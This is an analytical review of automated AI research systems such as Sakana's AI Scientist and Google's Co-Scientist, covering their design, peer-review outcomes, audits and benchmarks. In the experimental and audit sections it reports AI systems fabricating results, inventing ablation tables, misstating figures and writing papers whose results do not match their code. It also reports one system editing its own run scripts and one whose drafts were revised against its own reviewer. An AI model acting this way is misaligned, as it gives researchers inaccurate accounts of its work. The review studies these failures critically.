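# Automating AI research: Sakana's AI Scientist, Google's Co-Scientist and automated AI R&amp;D

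## How the AI Scientist and Co-Scientist work

Automated AI research means using AI systems to choose research questions about AI, design and run experiments, interpret the results and write them up. Programs have helped with single steps of science for decades. Since 2024 several groups have built systems that try to join the steps together, two of which are much better known than the rest. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and university partners in Britain and Canada, produces complete papers about machine learning. Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses, so far mostly in biomedicine, for human scientists to test. Because the AI Scientist works on machine learning, it is also an early attempt to automate AI R&D, the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Automating AI R&D gets special attention because AI that improves AI might speed up its own development,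 which forecasters call takeoff.

End-to-end automation means that one system carries out every step of a research project, from the idea to the written result, without people changing the work. People may still select which outputs to pursue. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report that nobody modified the papers their system submitted to a conference workshop, but that they picked the most promising outputs by hand at each stage. They argue that the system would have produced the same papers without this selection, among a larger number of papers and at a higher total cost. That seems right as far as authorship goes, but it leaves open how good the other papers were.

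Attempts to automate research date back to at least the 1960s, when the Stanford program DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules from mass-spectrometry data. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician used rules of thumb to combine simple mathematical concepts and kept the combinations that scored as interesting. The robot scientist Adam, which Ross King and colleagues described in 2009, formed hypotheses about which yeast genes code for particular enzymes and then tested them with laboratory robotics. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The AI Scientist* that earlier attempts to automate research relied on people to restrict the space of possible discoveries in advance, which took expertise and kept the programs narrow.

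Large language models loosened that limit, since a model that can write text and code can at least attempt almost any project that runs on a computer. Sakana and Google both used existing models instead of training new ones, and each built a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a sequence of steps. An agent is a language model that acts in steps and uses tools, such as a code interpreter or web search. Both systems also depend on test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it works on a task rather than during training, and much of their design is meant to use more of it productively.

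### The template-based AI Scientist

The 2024 version starts from a template, a small working experiment that people have coded beforehand. Lu and colleagues prepared three. The first trains diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The second trains a small language model on texts such as the works of Shakespeare. The third studies grokking, in which a network suddenly improves on unseen examples long after fitting its training data. Each template also contains plotting code and an empty conference paper in LaTeX, the field's typesetting language.

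The language model starts with a template and one or two sample ideas and builds an archive of research ideas. For each idea, it writes a description and an experimental plan, then scores its own proposal from 1 to 10 for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It sees the existing archive when it writes the next idea, so it can build on earlier ones. It then queries Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers, for up to ten rounds and discards ideas that are too similar to published work. This is a weak filter. The same model writes the idea, chooses the search terms and judges the result, and in one run with Claude Sonnet 3.5, 49 of 51 ideas passed.

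In the full design, the system also adds the review scores of finished papers to the archive, so that later ideas can build on earlier successes. In the 2024 runs, Lu and colleagues skipped this step and generated all the ideas up front to save time. They saw no drop in average review scores, but they did not test the open-ended loop that the paper's title refers to.

For each surviving idea, an open-source coding assistant called Aider plans up to five experiments and edits the template to run them in order. If the code crashes or exceeds the limit of two hours per experiment, the scaffold sends the error message back to Aider, which can try to fix the code up to four times. After each experiment, Aider writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal and revises the plan for the next one. Because Aider can change any of the code, the system sometimes edited its own run scripts.

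The AI Scientist writes the paper section by section, from the introduction to the conclusion, using the earlier sections as context for each new one. It writes the related-work section last, after up to 20 further rounds of literature search. A final pass trims repetition, and Aider corrects any LaTeX errors. The prompts allow only real results because the system sometimes made them up. An early prompt demanded ablation studies, experiments that remove one part of a method to find out what it contributes, and the system sometimes invented a whole table of them when it had not run any.

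In the last step, the Automated Reviewer, a separate language-model system, scores the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2024 it ran on GPT-4o, wrote five reviews and merged them into one, at a cost of $0.25 to $0.50 per review. Lu and colleagues reported that its accuracy was close to that of human reviewers. It could read only a paper's text, not its figures.

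Far fewer papers than ideas came out of the line, and how many fewer depended heavily on the model. These are the results for the diffusion template, with the cost per paper worked out from the totals:

| Model | Ideas | Passed novelty check | Finished papers | Total cost | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 51 | 49 | 38 | about $250 | $6.58 |
| GPT-4o | 51 | 41 | 16 | about $300 | $18.75 |
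| DeepSeek Coder | 51 | 42 | 31 | about $10 | $0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51 | 31 | 21 | about $120 | $5.71 |

Lu and colleagues state a cost of around $10 to $15 per paper. No single row of the table falls in that range, but the combined average for the two strongest models across all three templates does. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o together finished 128 papers for about $1,650, or $12.89 each. These totals almost certainly exclude hardware, since a run took about 12 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, and the DeepSeek total of $10 would not rent eight H100s for nearly that long. The totals also leave out the labor of writing the templates.

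Only 17 of GPT-4o's 41 ideas got through the experiment stage. On the language-modeling template, 30 ideas did, but only 16 became papers because the model often wrote LaTeX that would not compile. The Automated Reviewer gave the 38 Claude papers an average score of only 3.82. The best got a 6, which is about the average score human reviewers give accepted NeurIPS papers.

### One paper from idea to review

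Lu and colleagues examine one of the Claude papers, "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", in some detail. The diffusion template trains tiny models to generate points in a plane that form a shape, such as a dinosaur. In the sixth round of idea generation, the system proposed a model that treats overall shape and fine detail separately. It scored this idea 9 for interestingness and 8 for both feasibility and novelty.

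The template sends each noisy point through a single network. Aider replaced that network with two parallel ones, a "global" branch for the original point and a "local" branch for an enlarged version of it. Another small network sets the weights for mixing the two outputs, based on how far the denoising has progressed. The researchers were impressed that the system revised this weighting network after weak early results.

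The change helped on the dinosaur dataset. KL divergence, roughly the distance between the generated points and the true distribution, fell from 0.989 to 0.862, a reduction of 12.8% (lower is better). The researchers confirmed that the paper's main figures matched the experimental logs. On another dataset, two interlocking half-moons, the divergence rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which the paper wrongly reported as a "3.3% improvement".

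Other errors were harder to spot. The paper listed its hardware as V100 processors, but the run had used H100s, and the system had no way to find out. The enlarging step turned each point's two coordinates into four numbers, but the code then read only the first two, so the "local" branch never received a richer input. The method worked somewhat, but probably not for the reason given in the paper. The researchers suspect that the two branches had come to act as a mixture of experts, in which parts of a network specialize in different inputs. The added size may also explain the improvement, since the new code contains two networks as big as the old one. Lu and colleagues admit that the system has trouble running comparisons that control for the number of parameters.

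The Automated Reviewer gave the paper a 5 and the verdict "Reject". Its review criticized the simple two-dimensional datasets, which humans had chosen, and the thin theoretical justification. The review also requested more detail on the enlarging step but did not identify the bug. The researchers compared the system to a beginner in machine learning who can carry out an idea competently but may not understand why it works. This comparison is about right, except that it overrates the system's handling of the half-moons.

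### The template-free version

A hand-written template takes work to produce for every new topic and limits ideas to what its starting code can support. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) removed the template in *The AI Scientist-v2*. Their system starts from a broad topic and drafts proposals that read like grant abstracts, searching the literature as it drafts instead of only afterwards. It then writes its own code from scratch, using public datasets from Hugging Face where it can. This version produced the paper that passed peer review at a workshop.

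Without a template, the code might not run, so the experiments need more structure. A manager agent takes them through four stages. In the first, the system builds a minimal prototype, stopping once the code works. In the second, it tunes settings such as the learning rate until training is stable and the program has run on at least two datasets. In the third, it runs the main experiments until the computing budget runs out, and suggests harder ones if they finish much faster than the time allotted. In the fourth, it runs ablation studies.

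Within each stage, the system runs a tree search. In the template-based version, each change built on the one before, so a poor early choice could spoil everything after it. Each node in the tree is one complete attempt at an experiment, consisting of a plan, a program, its results or error message, its figures and comments on them. The system labels a node "buggy" if the code crashed and "non-buggy" if it worked. At each iteration, it selects several nodes and creates a new one from each in parallel. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node to repair. Otherwise it picks a working node to improve, preferring the one that a language model rates most promising based on its measurements, training behavior and plots. When the stage ends, a language model chooses the best node as the root of the next stage's tree. The manager also repeats the best experiments with different random seeds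 to obtain averages and standard deviations for the paper.

In their 2026 paper, Lu and colleagues show one such tree from a run on networks that rely on shortcuts. The first program built a set of handwritten digits whose colors revealed the answer, to test whether slowing the learning of certain weights would make a network depend less on color. Later nodes fixed a crash, balanced the groups in the data and added photographs of faces and birds. The ablations then varied details of the method, such as the length of its warm-up period.

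A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, inspects every plot. The system marks a node as buggy if a plot has a missing legend or a misleading axis, even if the code ran. The same kind of model compares figures with their captions when the system revises the paper. These checks fill a gap in the 2024 design, but they would not catch a flawed experiment with a clear plot.

The models changed as new ones came out. Yamada and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code, GPT-4o for feedback and reasoning models such as o1 for revising the text. The setup in the 2026 *Nature* paper uses OpenAI's o3 for ideas and code critique, Claude Sonnet 4 for code, GPT-4o for images and o4-mini for reviewing. Each experiment may run for an hour, and a whole paper takes from several hours to over 15. Lu and colleagues also found that papers scored higher when the tree search had a larger node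 budget. The scores came from their own Automated Reviewer, so the finding depends on how well that program judges papers.

### Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist applies its test-time compute to the hypothesis itself. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes a group of agents that all run on Google's Gemini 2.0 models but have different instructions. A scientist enters a research goal in ordinary language, from a single sentence to a long document with hundreds of papers attached. The system turns the goal into a list of constraints and criteria for judging hypotheses. A Supervisor agent then queues tasks and divides computing resources among six specialized agents. It periodically measures progress, such as whether new ideas are doing better than refinements of old ones, and shifts resources accordingly.

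The Generation agent produces the first hypotheses by searching the literature, simulating debates among experts and looking for chains of testable assumptions that could lead to something new. The Reflection agent acts as a peer reviewer. It quickly discards obvious failures, checks the remaining hypotheses against published work, and breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions to examine them one at a time. If an assumption fails, the agent checks whether the core idea depended on it.

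The Ranking agent runs a tournament among the hypotheses. The Proximity agent measures how similar they are, which helps to remove duplicates and match similar hypotheses against each other. The Evolution agent combines, simplifies or extends the top-ranked hypotheses, or deliberately generates different ones. Its revisions enter the tournament as new hypotheses and don't overwrite the originals, so a bad revision cannot damage a good hypothesis.

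The Meta-review agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a drug for the nerve disease ALS that may not cross from the blood into the brain. If some reviews miss this problem, the meta-review makes sure that later reviews check for it. This feedback improves the system during a run without retraining the model.

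Gottweis and colleagues compared the system's performance with and without some of these parts. The evidence for literature search is strong. The Reflection agent gave 200 ideas from already published papers, which should have scored low for novelty, an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. The evidence for the Evolution agent is weaker than their description of it as critical suggests. On GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, refinement raised the share of correct top answers from 70.9% to 75.4%, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −2 to 11 percentage points. On the published ideas, refinement raised the average quality score from 4.7 to 5.6, and the confidence interval for that gain barely excludes zero.

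### How the tournament ranks hypotheses

The tournament uses Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. In each match, the Ranking agent compares two hypotheses and picks a winner. It simulates a scientific debate over several turns before judging top-ranked hypotheses, but uses a single exchange for lower-ranked ones. The debates use more compute, but they largely remove a bias in simpler comparisons, where the hypothesis presented second tended to win.

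In the standard Elo system the ratings before a match imply an expected score. For a hypothesis with rating A against an opponent with rating B, it is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

After the match the rating changes to

new A = A + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating. Suppose that a hypothesis rated 1200 beats one rated 1400. Its expected score was 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. With K at 32, purely for illustration, it gains 32 × 0.76, about 24 points, and the loser drops by the same amount. Had the favorite won, only about 8 points would have changed hands. Upsets therefore move ratings a lot and expected results barely move them, which lets a strong newcomer climb after a few matches.

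With a fixed K, one side gains the points the other loses, so the average rating stays at 1200 however good or bad the hypotheses are. A rating of 1500 means that a language model tends to judge a hypothesis better than its rivals in the same tournament. Gottweis and colleagues tested whether these judgments are accurate by entering GPQA questions as research goals. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This is somewhat reassuring, but GPQA questions have known answers, and good answers to open research problems may need quite different qualities.

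The AI Scientist runs its own experiments, but Co-Scientist leaves them to people. It produces a ranked list of hypotheses and an overview of possible research directions, and people decide what to test. They can also step in earlier by changing the goal, reviewing hypotheses or entering their own in the tournament. People run the experiments partly because testing drugs on leukemia cells needs a laboratory, whereas a machine learning experiment is a program. But Gottweis and colleagues also designed the system to collaborate with scientists. In their leukemia study, some of the suggested drugs inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. An expert clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal, and choosing candidates from the finished list took about three more hours before laboratory work began.

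## What reviewers, independent re-runs and laboratory tests found

### The workshop experiment

The AI Scientist's best-known result is a paper that passed peer review in 2025. The team submitted three papers by the template-free version to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a top machine learning conference. Workshops run alongside the main conference and take more preliminary work. This one, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", was for studies of where deep learning falls short. Its reviewers assessed 43 papers in total. They knew that some came from an AI system but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing such papers.

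Lu and colleagues filtered the system's output by hand, choosing papers that fit the workshop's topic, were correctly formatted, and came with code that ran without errors and implemented the idea. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) adds that the company picked the three papers it thought were best, with some weight on diversity. The code check matters most because the system often implements ideas incorrectly, so the submitted papers were probably sounder than its usual output.

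Reviewers gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. It reported a negative result about a training method meant to help networks recombine what they have learned. The other two papers scored below the acceptance threshold. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed in advance, because researchers had not yet settled on rules for publishing AI-written work.

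Because of the withdrawal, the organizers never carried out the final step, a meta-review that can overrule the scores. They told the team that they would very likely have accepted the paper. The team also reviewed all three papers as if for the main conference and concluded that none was good enough. It found several errors, including a citation that credited a type of network from 1997 to a 2016 textbook. The team seems to have become stricter over time, since Sakana AI wrote in 2025 that the three papers might qualify for a workshop, while Lu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that only one did.

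One acceptance out of three is weak evidence, because the workshop accepted 70% of its submissions. If three average papers each had a 70% chance, independently of one another, the chance of at least one acceptance was

1 − 0.3³ = 1 − 0.027 = 0.973

or about 97%. Three average papers would get 2.1 acceptances on average, so a single one is a below-average result. Much worse papers would often manage it too. With a 30% chance each, at least one of three would get in 66% of the time. The experiment does show that the system, with people choosing among its outputs, can produce a paper that experts rate as highly as typical human work at a workshop. It gives little information about the system's usual output or about its chances at the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

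### The limits of blind review

A larger experiment of the same kind would still have problems. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second round of review. Submissions have also grown so fast that many reviewers are not experts on the papers they get, and NeurIPS does not ask them to verify every line. A reviewer with only a few hours can easily miss an error that running the code would make obvious.

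Selective reporting is a bigger problem for claims about AI. Papers cost so little to generate that a developer can submit many, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. If each paper had a 5% chance of acceptance, 20 submissions would yield at least one acceptance 64% of the time. Sakana's team avoided this problem by submitting to a single venue and reporting both rejections. Kirgis and colleagues would rather have researchers with unpublished papers grade an agent's attempt at the question their own paper addresses.

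The company Intology says that ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings, which is a higher bar than a workshop. Kirgis and colleagues point out that people helped to prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the reviewers, so this was not quite end-to-end automation. The acceptance is still better evidence than the workshop paper of what a system can achieve with some help, but a single case cannot show how often a system can achieve it. Acceptance also depends heavily on the venue. According to Sakana AI, an ICLR track for short papers accepted another group's partly AI-written work even though its reviewers had, on average, recommended rejection.

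### The Automated Reviewer's errors

Lu and colleagues could not ask people to review every paper their system produced, so they used the Automated Reviewer to compare models and computing budgets. They tested it on ICLR papers with known decisions, including papers from 2025, which the underlying model could not have seen in training. Its balanced accuracy was 0.69 on the older papers and 0.66 on the 2025 papers. The human benchmark, from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, is also 0.66. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people, but note that the comparison is inexact because the two conferences received different papers.

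The error rates behind those averages are very different. In this table a "good" paper is simply one that the conference accepted:

| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers accepted | 48% | 83% |
| Good papers rejected | 52% | 17% |
| Bad papers rejected | 83% | 48% |
| Bad papers accepted | 17% | 52% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.73 | 0.63 |

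Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good papers accepted and the share of bad papers rejected. It is 0.655 for both people, (0.48 + 0.83) / 2, and the program, (0.83 + 0.48) / 2. But people reject about half of the good papers, while the program accepts about half of the bad ones.

This matters a great deal when most papers are bad. If 32 of 100 submissions were good, as at the main conference, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 62, of which 27 (43%) would be good. A human committee would accept about 27, of which 15 (57%) would be good. If an AI system wrote 100 papers and only 5 were good, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 54, of which only 4 would be good, so its approval would be very weak evidence that a paper was good.

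Lu and colleagues also report that the program has a higher F1 score than human reviewers, 0.67 to 0.49 on the 2025 papers. F1 combines the share of accepted papers that are good with the share of good papers that are accepted. It favors lenient reviewers because it doesn't count correct rejections of bad papers. About 44% of the 2025 test papers were good, so a program that accepted everything would have scored 0.61, well above the human score.

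The reported rise in paper quality is based on this reviewer's scores. Lu and colleagues had the AI Scientist write papers with models released at different times and found that papers from newer models scored higher. A model's release date accounts for about half of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.517). Leniency alone could not produce this trend, since it would raise the scores of old and new papers alike. But the reviewer is given only the finished manuscript, and newer models write smoother prose and make cleaner figures, which could raise scores even if the experiments were no better. The experiments probably did improve, because newer models are also better at programming, but the trend cannot show by how much. Even if the scores are accurate, the latest papers only approach the borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

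### Papers checked against their code

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reader can miss by seeing only the manuscript. They gave short guidelines to three commercial coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent carried out whole research projects on 13 computer science topics, three times per topic. Together they produced 117 papers for about $9 each.

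The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a program that reads only the manuscript, scored all of them. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, slightly above the 5.42 that the program gave a typical human submission to ICLR 2025. But the program barely distinguished the human papers that ICLR had accepted from those it had rejected. Their average scores were 5.59 and 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 for human reviewers. Zhang and colleagues then read the program's reviews and labeled each as favorable or not. The reviews were favorable for 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. Sakana's program has the same 52% error rate on rejected papers, so such programs may commonly be lenient toward weak papers.

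Next, the three agents reviewed every paper with the code and logs in front of them. Average scores fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper by hand:

| Share of papers with the fault | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results or methods that do not match the code | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or faulty references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
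| Too few experiments to support the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Planned experiments missing | 18% | 21% | 33% |

Codex was the most honest of the three, partly because it attempted less. It planned about 6 experiments per project, compared with 11 for Claude Code and 13 for Kimi Code, and often presented its papers as pilot studies. Codex's scores fell slightly when it repeated the machine learning topics on faster processors. Zhang and colleagues judge that none of the 117 papers would get into a top venue.

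The audit did not include human papers, some of which would surely fail it too. A mismatch rate of 77% is still hard to excuse, and the large differences between agents suggest that fabrication depends heavily on the model and its tools.

### An independent re-run of the 2024 version

*Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) is older but remains the most detailed outside test of Sakana's own system. The researchers ran the template-based version with GPT-4o, and Baumgart, a third-year computer science student, did the setup and coding. The topic was reducing the energy used by recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. The template trained a simple algorithm on a small set of film ratings. The researchers supplied two starting ideas, and the system added ten.

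The system labeled all 12 ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known way to train a model on small portions of data. It also labeled e-fold cross-validation as novel, although this was one of the two starting ideas and already had published papers under that name. Five of the 12 experiments never ran because of coding errors. Some of the others ran but tested the wrong thing. In the e-fold experiment, the system was supposed to compare four settings but left the value at 2 throughout. It also failed to re-run the standard method for comparison, which made the new method appear to have an advantage that its design rules out.

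The seven resulting papers cited a median of five sources each, and only 5 of the 34 citations dated from 2020 or later. Four of the papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Another reported an energy saving because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although the method used more memory. The system's own reviewer rejected all seven and made some fair criticisms, but missed the worst errors. It also rejected nine of ten human-written papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. On this small sample, the 2024 reviewer was far too strict, whereas the 2026 version is too lenient.

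Beel and colleagues nevertheless call the system a significant leap forward. The model cost $42 for the whole project, or $6 per paper, and each paper took about 3.5 hours of human work, not counting installation. Beel and colleagues estimate that an undergraduate would need 20 to 40 hours for similar work, and they compare the results to the work of an unmotivated student rushing to meet a deadline. The praise for speed is fair as long as nobody has to rely on the papers, because checking them properly could easily take longer than the hours saved.

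Beel and colleagues' test was narrow, covering one topic, one dataset and one model. That model, GPT-4o, had finished far fewer papers than Claude Sonnet 3.5 in Sakana's own runs. The template-free version searches for datasets, searches the literature earlier, repeats runs and checks figures, which addresses several of the faults the team found. The *Nature* paper still lists naive ideas, incorrect implementations, weak methods, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations among the common failures. Beel and colleagues found most of these errors too, though the paper does not show how much rarer they have become.

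### Co-Scientist's ratings and drug candidates

Gottweis and colleagues had experts rate Co-Scientist's hypotheses and had laboratories test them. Biomedical experts wrote difficult research goals and, for 11 of those goals, compared Co-Scientist's output with that of two Gemini models and OpenAI's o1. Co-Scientist received the best average ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09). Its average preference rank was 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

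Gottweis and colleagues describe Co-Scientist as the experts' preferred system, but the margin is tiny. If experts ranked the four systems at random, each system would average a rank of 2.5, or a total of 27.5 over 11 goals. Co-Scientist's total was 26, a difference that could easily be luck. Co-Scientist also overtook the experts' best guesses in Elo rating, but its own Ranking agent did the judging.

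The laboratory results are more convincing. For acute myeloid leukemia, a fast-growing blood cancer, experts chose five existing drugs from the system's suggestions, and three of them inhibited leukemia cells. Gottweis and colleagues then tested three suggestions that were new for this disease, and one worked: KIRA6, a compound that blocks an enzyme involved in the cell's response to stress. It halved the viability of cells from the leukemia line KG-1a at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while non-leukemic control cells required 180 nanomolar, 18 times as much.

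But in two other leukemia lines, the figures were 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. The control cells were about five and ten times more sensitive than these lines, respectively, so any dose that worked on the cancer cells would harm the control cells more. KIRA6 may suit some kinds of leukemia, but a favorable result in one line out of three is weak evidence for a drug. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, says that even the promising candidates need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing.

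A hit rate also means little without knowing how often an expert's own choices would succeed. Gary Peltz of Stanford tested both his own and Co-Scientist's drug choices for liver fibrosis, or scarring, on organoids, which are small clusters of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the two drugs Peltz picked had no benefit, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked fibrosis and helped liver cells regenerate. The best, the cancer drug vorinostat, blocked 91% of a damage response that can lead to scarring.

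Five drugs is a very small sample. If two of the five work and the picks were random, both would be among Co-Scientist's three 30% of the time. Peltz had also narrowed the search considerably. In PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, Peltz describes a single, carefully prepared prompt that specified both the type of biological mechanism and the organoid method. The drugs were not entirely new to the field either, since a handful of papers had already linked one of the successful ones to liver fibrosis. Finding those papers was useful, but it was more a matter of search than invention.

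### The gene-transfer hypothesis

Novelty is even more in question for Co-Scientist's most famous result. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of bacterial DNA that can package themselves in a protein shell and move to other cells. The shell can only enter a new cell if it has a tail, which it takes from a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). The group had spent years working out how these pieces of DNA spread between species that the same phage does not normally infect. It had found that the shells take tails from many different phages, but had not yet published this.

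According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, Co-Scientist returned five ranked explanations within two days of receiving the question. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* confirms that the top-ranked explanation matched the group's finding. The finding is unlikely to have leaked to the system because, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the results had stayed secret because of a pending patent, and the system received only the research question, an introduction and a list of references.

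But those materials were a large hint. *New Scientist* reported that they included a 2023 paper by the same group on how this family of DNA elements takes phage tails to spread. The researchers then believed that an element could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell, but they later learned that it can also pick up tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have found the answer partly because it overlooked the supposed limit that had misled the experts. Penadés accepted much of the objection, telling the magazine that "everything was already published, but in different bits" and that the system had put the bits together.

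This makes the result a better test of synthesis than of original thought. The system also had help with the synthesis, because the people who chose the question and the references already knew that an answer existed and roughly where to look. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that the study was "more of a showcase paper" and that it is no surprise for an AI to create new knowledge by combining existing information.

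*Sparks of original thought*, an online discussion, quotes Penadés's other reply alongside the *New Scientist* objection. Penadés said that the four lower-ranked hypotheses all made sense, and that the group had never thought of one of them and is now investigating it. That hypothesis would be a fairer test of originality, since nobody knew the answer when the system proposed it.

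## Controlled tests of whether AI can do AI research

A controlled test fixes the question, the budget and the grading method before an AI system starts work. AI agents now often match or beat experts on verifier-scored tasks, in which a program can grade the result against a fixed measure, such as a model's error on data it has not seen. They have done badly in the few tests of open-ended research. Such research has no fixed measure, so the researcher has to decide what evidence would answer the question and whether a failed experiment means that the idea was wrong.

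### Benchmarks with a fixed score

RE-Bench consists of seven research-engineering problems in machine learning, which agents and human experts attempt under time limits. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a 2026 survey, reports that agents from early 2025 did better than experts on AI research tasks when time was short but worse when they had plenty of time. The survey found no later results, so the comparison is badly out of date.

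*PostTrainBench* tests AI agents on post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into one that follows instructions and answers questions well. An agent gets ten hours and one H100 processor to improve one of four small models on one of seven benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and health questions. LLM Stats' *PostTrainBench* page lists only one model, MiniMax M3, at an average of 37.1%, so the record may well be higher. AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench* (2026) ranked Kimi K3 first in August at 36.6%.

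Agents do very well on MLE-Bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the data science site Kaggle. In *Pro² Agent*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that their system earned a medal in 70.7% of the competitions with 24 hours for each, and in 76.0% with 48 hours. The system keeps a list of problems that may be limiting its solution, gives each possible fix a confidence score, and tests one change at a time. On PostTrainBench it performed about as well as Claude Code with Opus 4.7, although it used the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash to write its code. This suggests that a good scaffold can make up for a weaker model on such tasks.

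Agents have also beaten experts at reducing measurable faults in AI models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents devise training methods against ten such faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers. But the researchers had at most eight hours each, and they might have caught up with more time.

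In 2026, AI also proved major results in mathematics, where people and computers can check a proof step by step. The physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* (2026) mostly extend a known result with known techniques. The paper suggests that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at such calculations, but that physics research as a whole still needs human experts.

### Choosing which experiments to run

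Most benchmarks mix two abilities, writing the code for an experiment and deciding which experiment to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates them by giving every participant the same coding agent, which runs on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The model under test describes each experiment in words, reads a report of the results and plans the next one, but it never writes or sees the experiment code. Human experts work the same way, and the coding agent is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. Better results should therefore reflect better choice and interpretation of experiments, which Jaffe and Sherburn call experimental research taste. Separating the two jobs does not seem to lower models' scores, since Opus 4.8 scored about the same when it did both itself.

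Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that models cannot train on the answers. They did publish one example that they left out of the test. Its goal is to select 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a messy pool ten times as large, in nine languages, so that a small model trained on the selection predicts unseen text well. Each attempt at a task can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task, and took the best attempt as the baseline. They then calculated

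compute multiplier = (GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score) / (GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score)

If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123, including their pay. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

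Final scores have not accelerated in this way. Relative to the experts' final scores, they have doubled about every 15 months since 2023. Both trends can hold because experiments usually bring diminishing returns. If an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours gaining a few points, a model that is only slightly ahead can reach the expert's final score in half the time. The 2.3 figure is therefore a saving in computing time and does not mean that Opus 5.5's results were 2.3 times as good.

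The leading models mostly combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 submissions, and it found no components new to the literature. It found none in the experts' submissions either, so tasks of this length may not require invention. The experts accounted for chance better. The strongest of them measured how much scores varied between repeated runs and ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

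### Improving on published methods

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests a Google Cloud system of the same name that turns a research problem into a finished paper. The 107 test problems came from papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences. The system looks for weaknesses in each published method and proposes ways around them. It tries an idea on part of the benchmark first and runs the full benchmark only if the idea looks promising. It then refines the best idea, tests which parts of it matter and writes the paper. A run takes two to three days and costs about $3,800.

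The system beat the published results on 86 of the 107 problems. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was only 7.7%, because some very large gains pull up the average. The system tunes its methods on the benchmarks it reports and then picks the best one, so some gains are probably larger than they would be on new data.

Two automated reviewers scored the papers. ScientistTwo uses one of them, ScholarPeer, to revise its drafts. It had no access to the other, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, during development. For the 49 papers on problems from the conference ICML, the two acceptance rates diverged as the system revised:

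| Rounds of revision | Accepted by ScholarPeer | Accepted by Stanford Agentic Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| One | 79.6% | 73.5% |
| Two | 93.9% | 69.4% |

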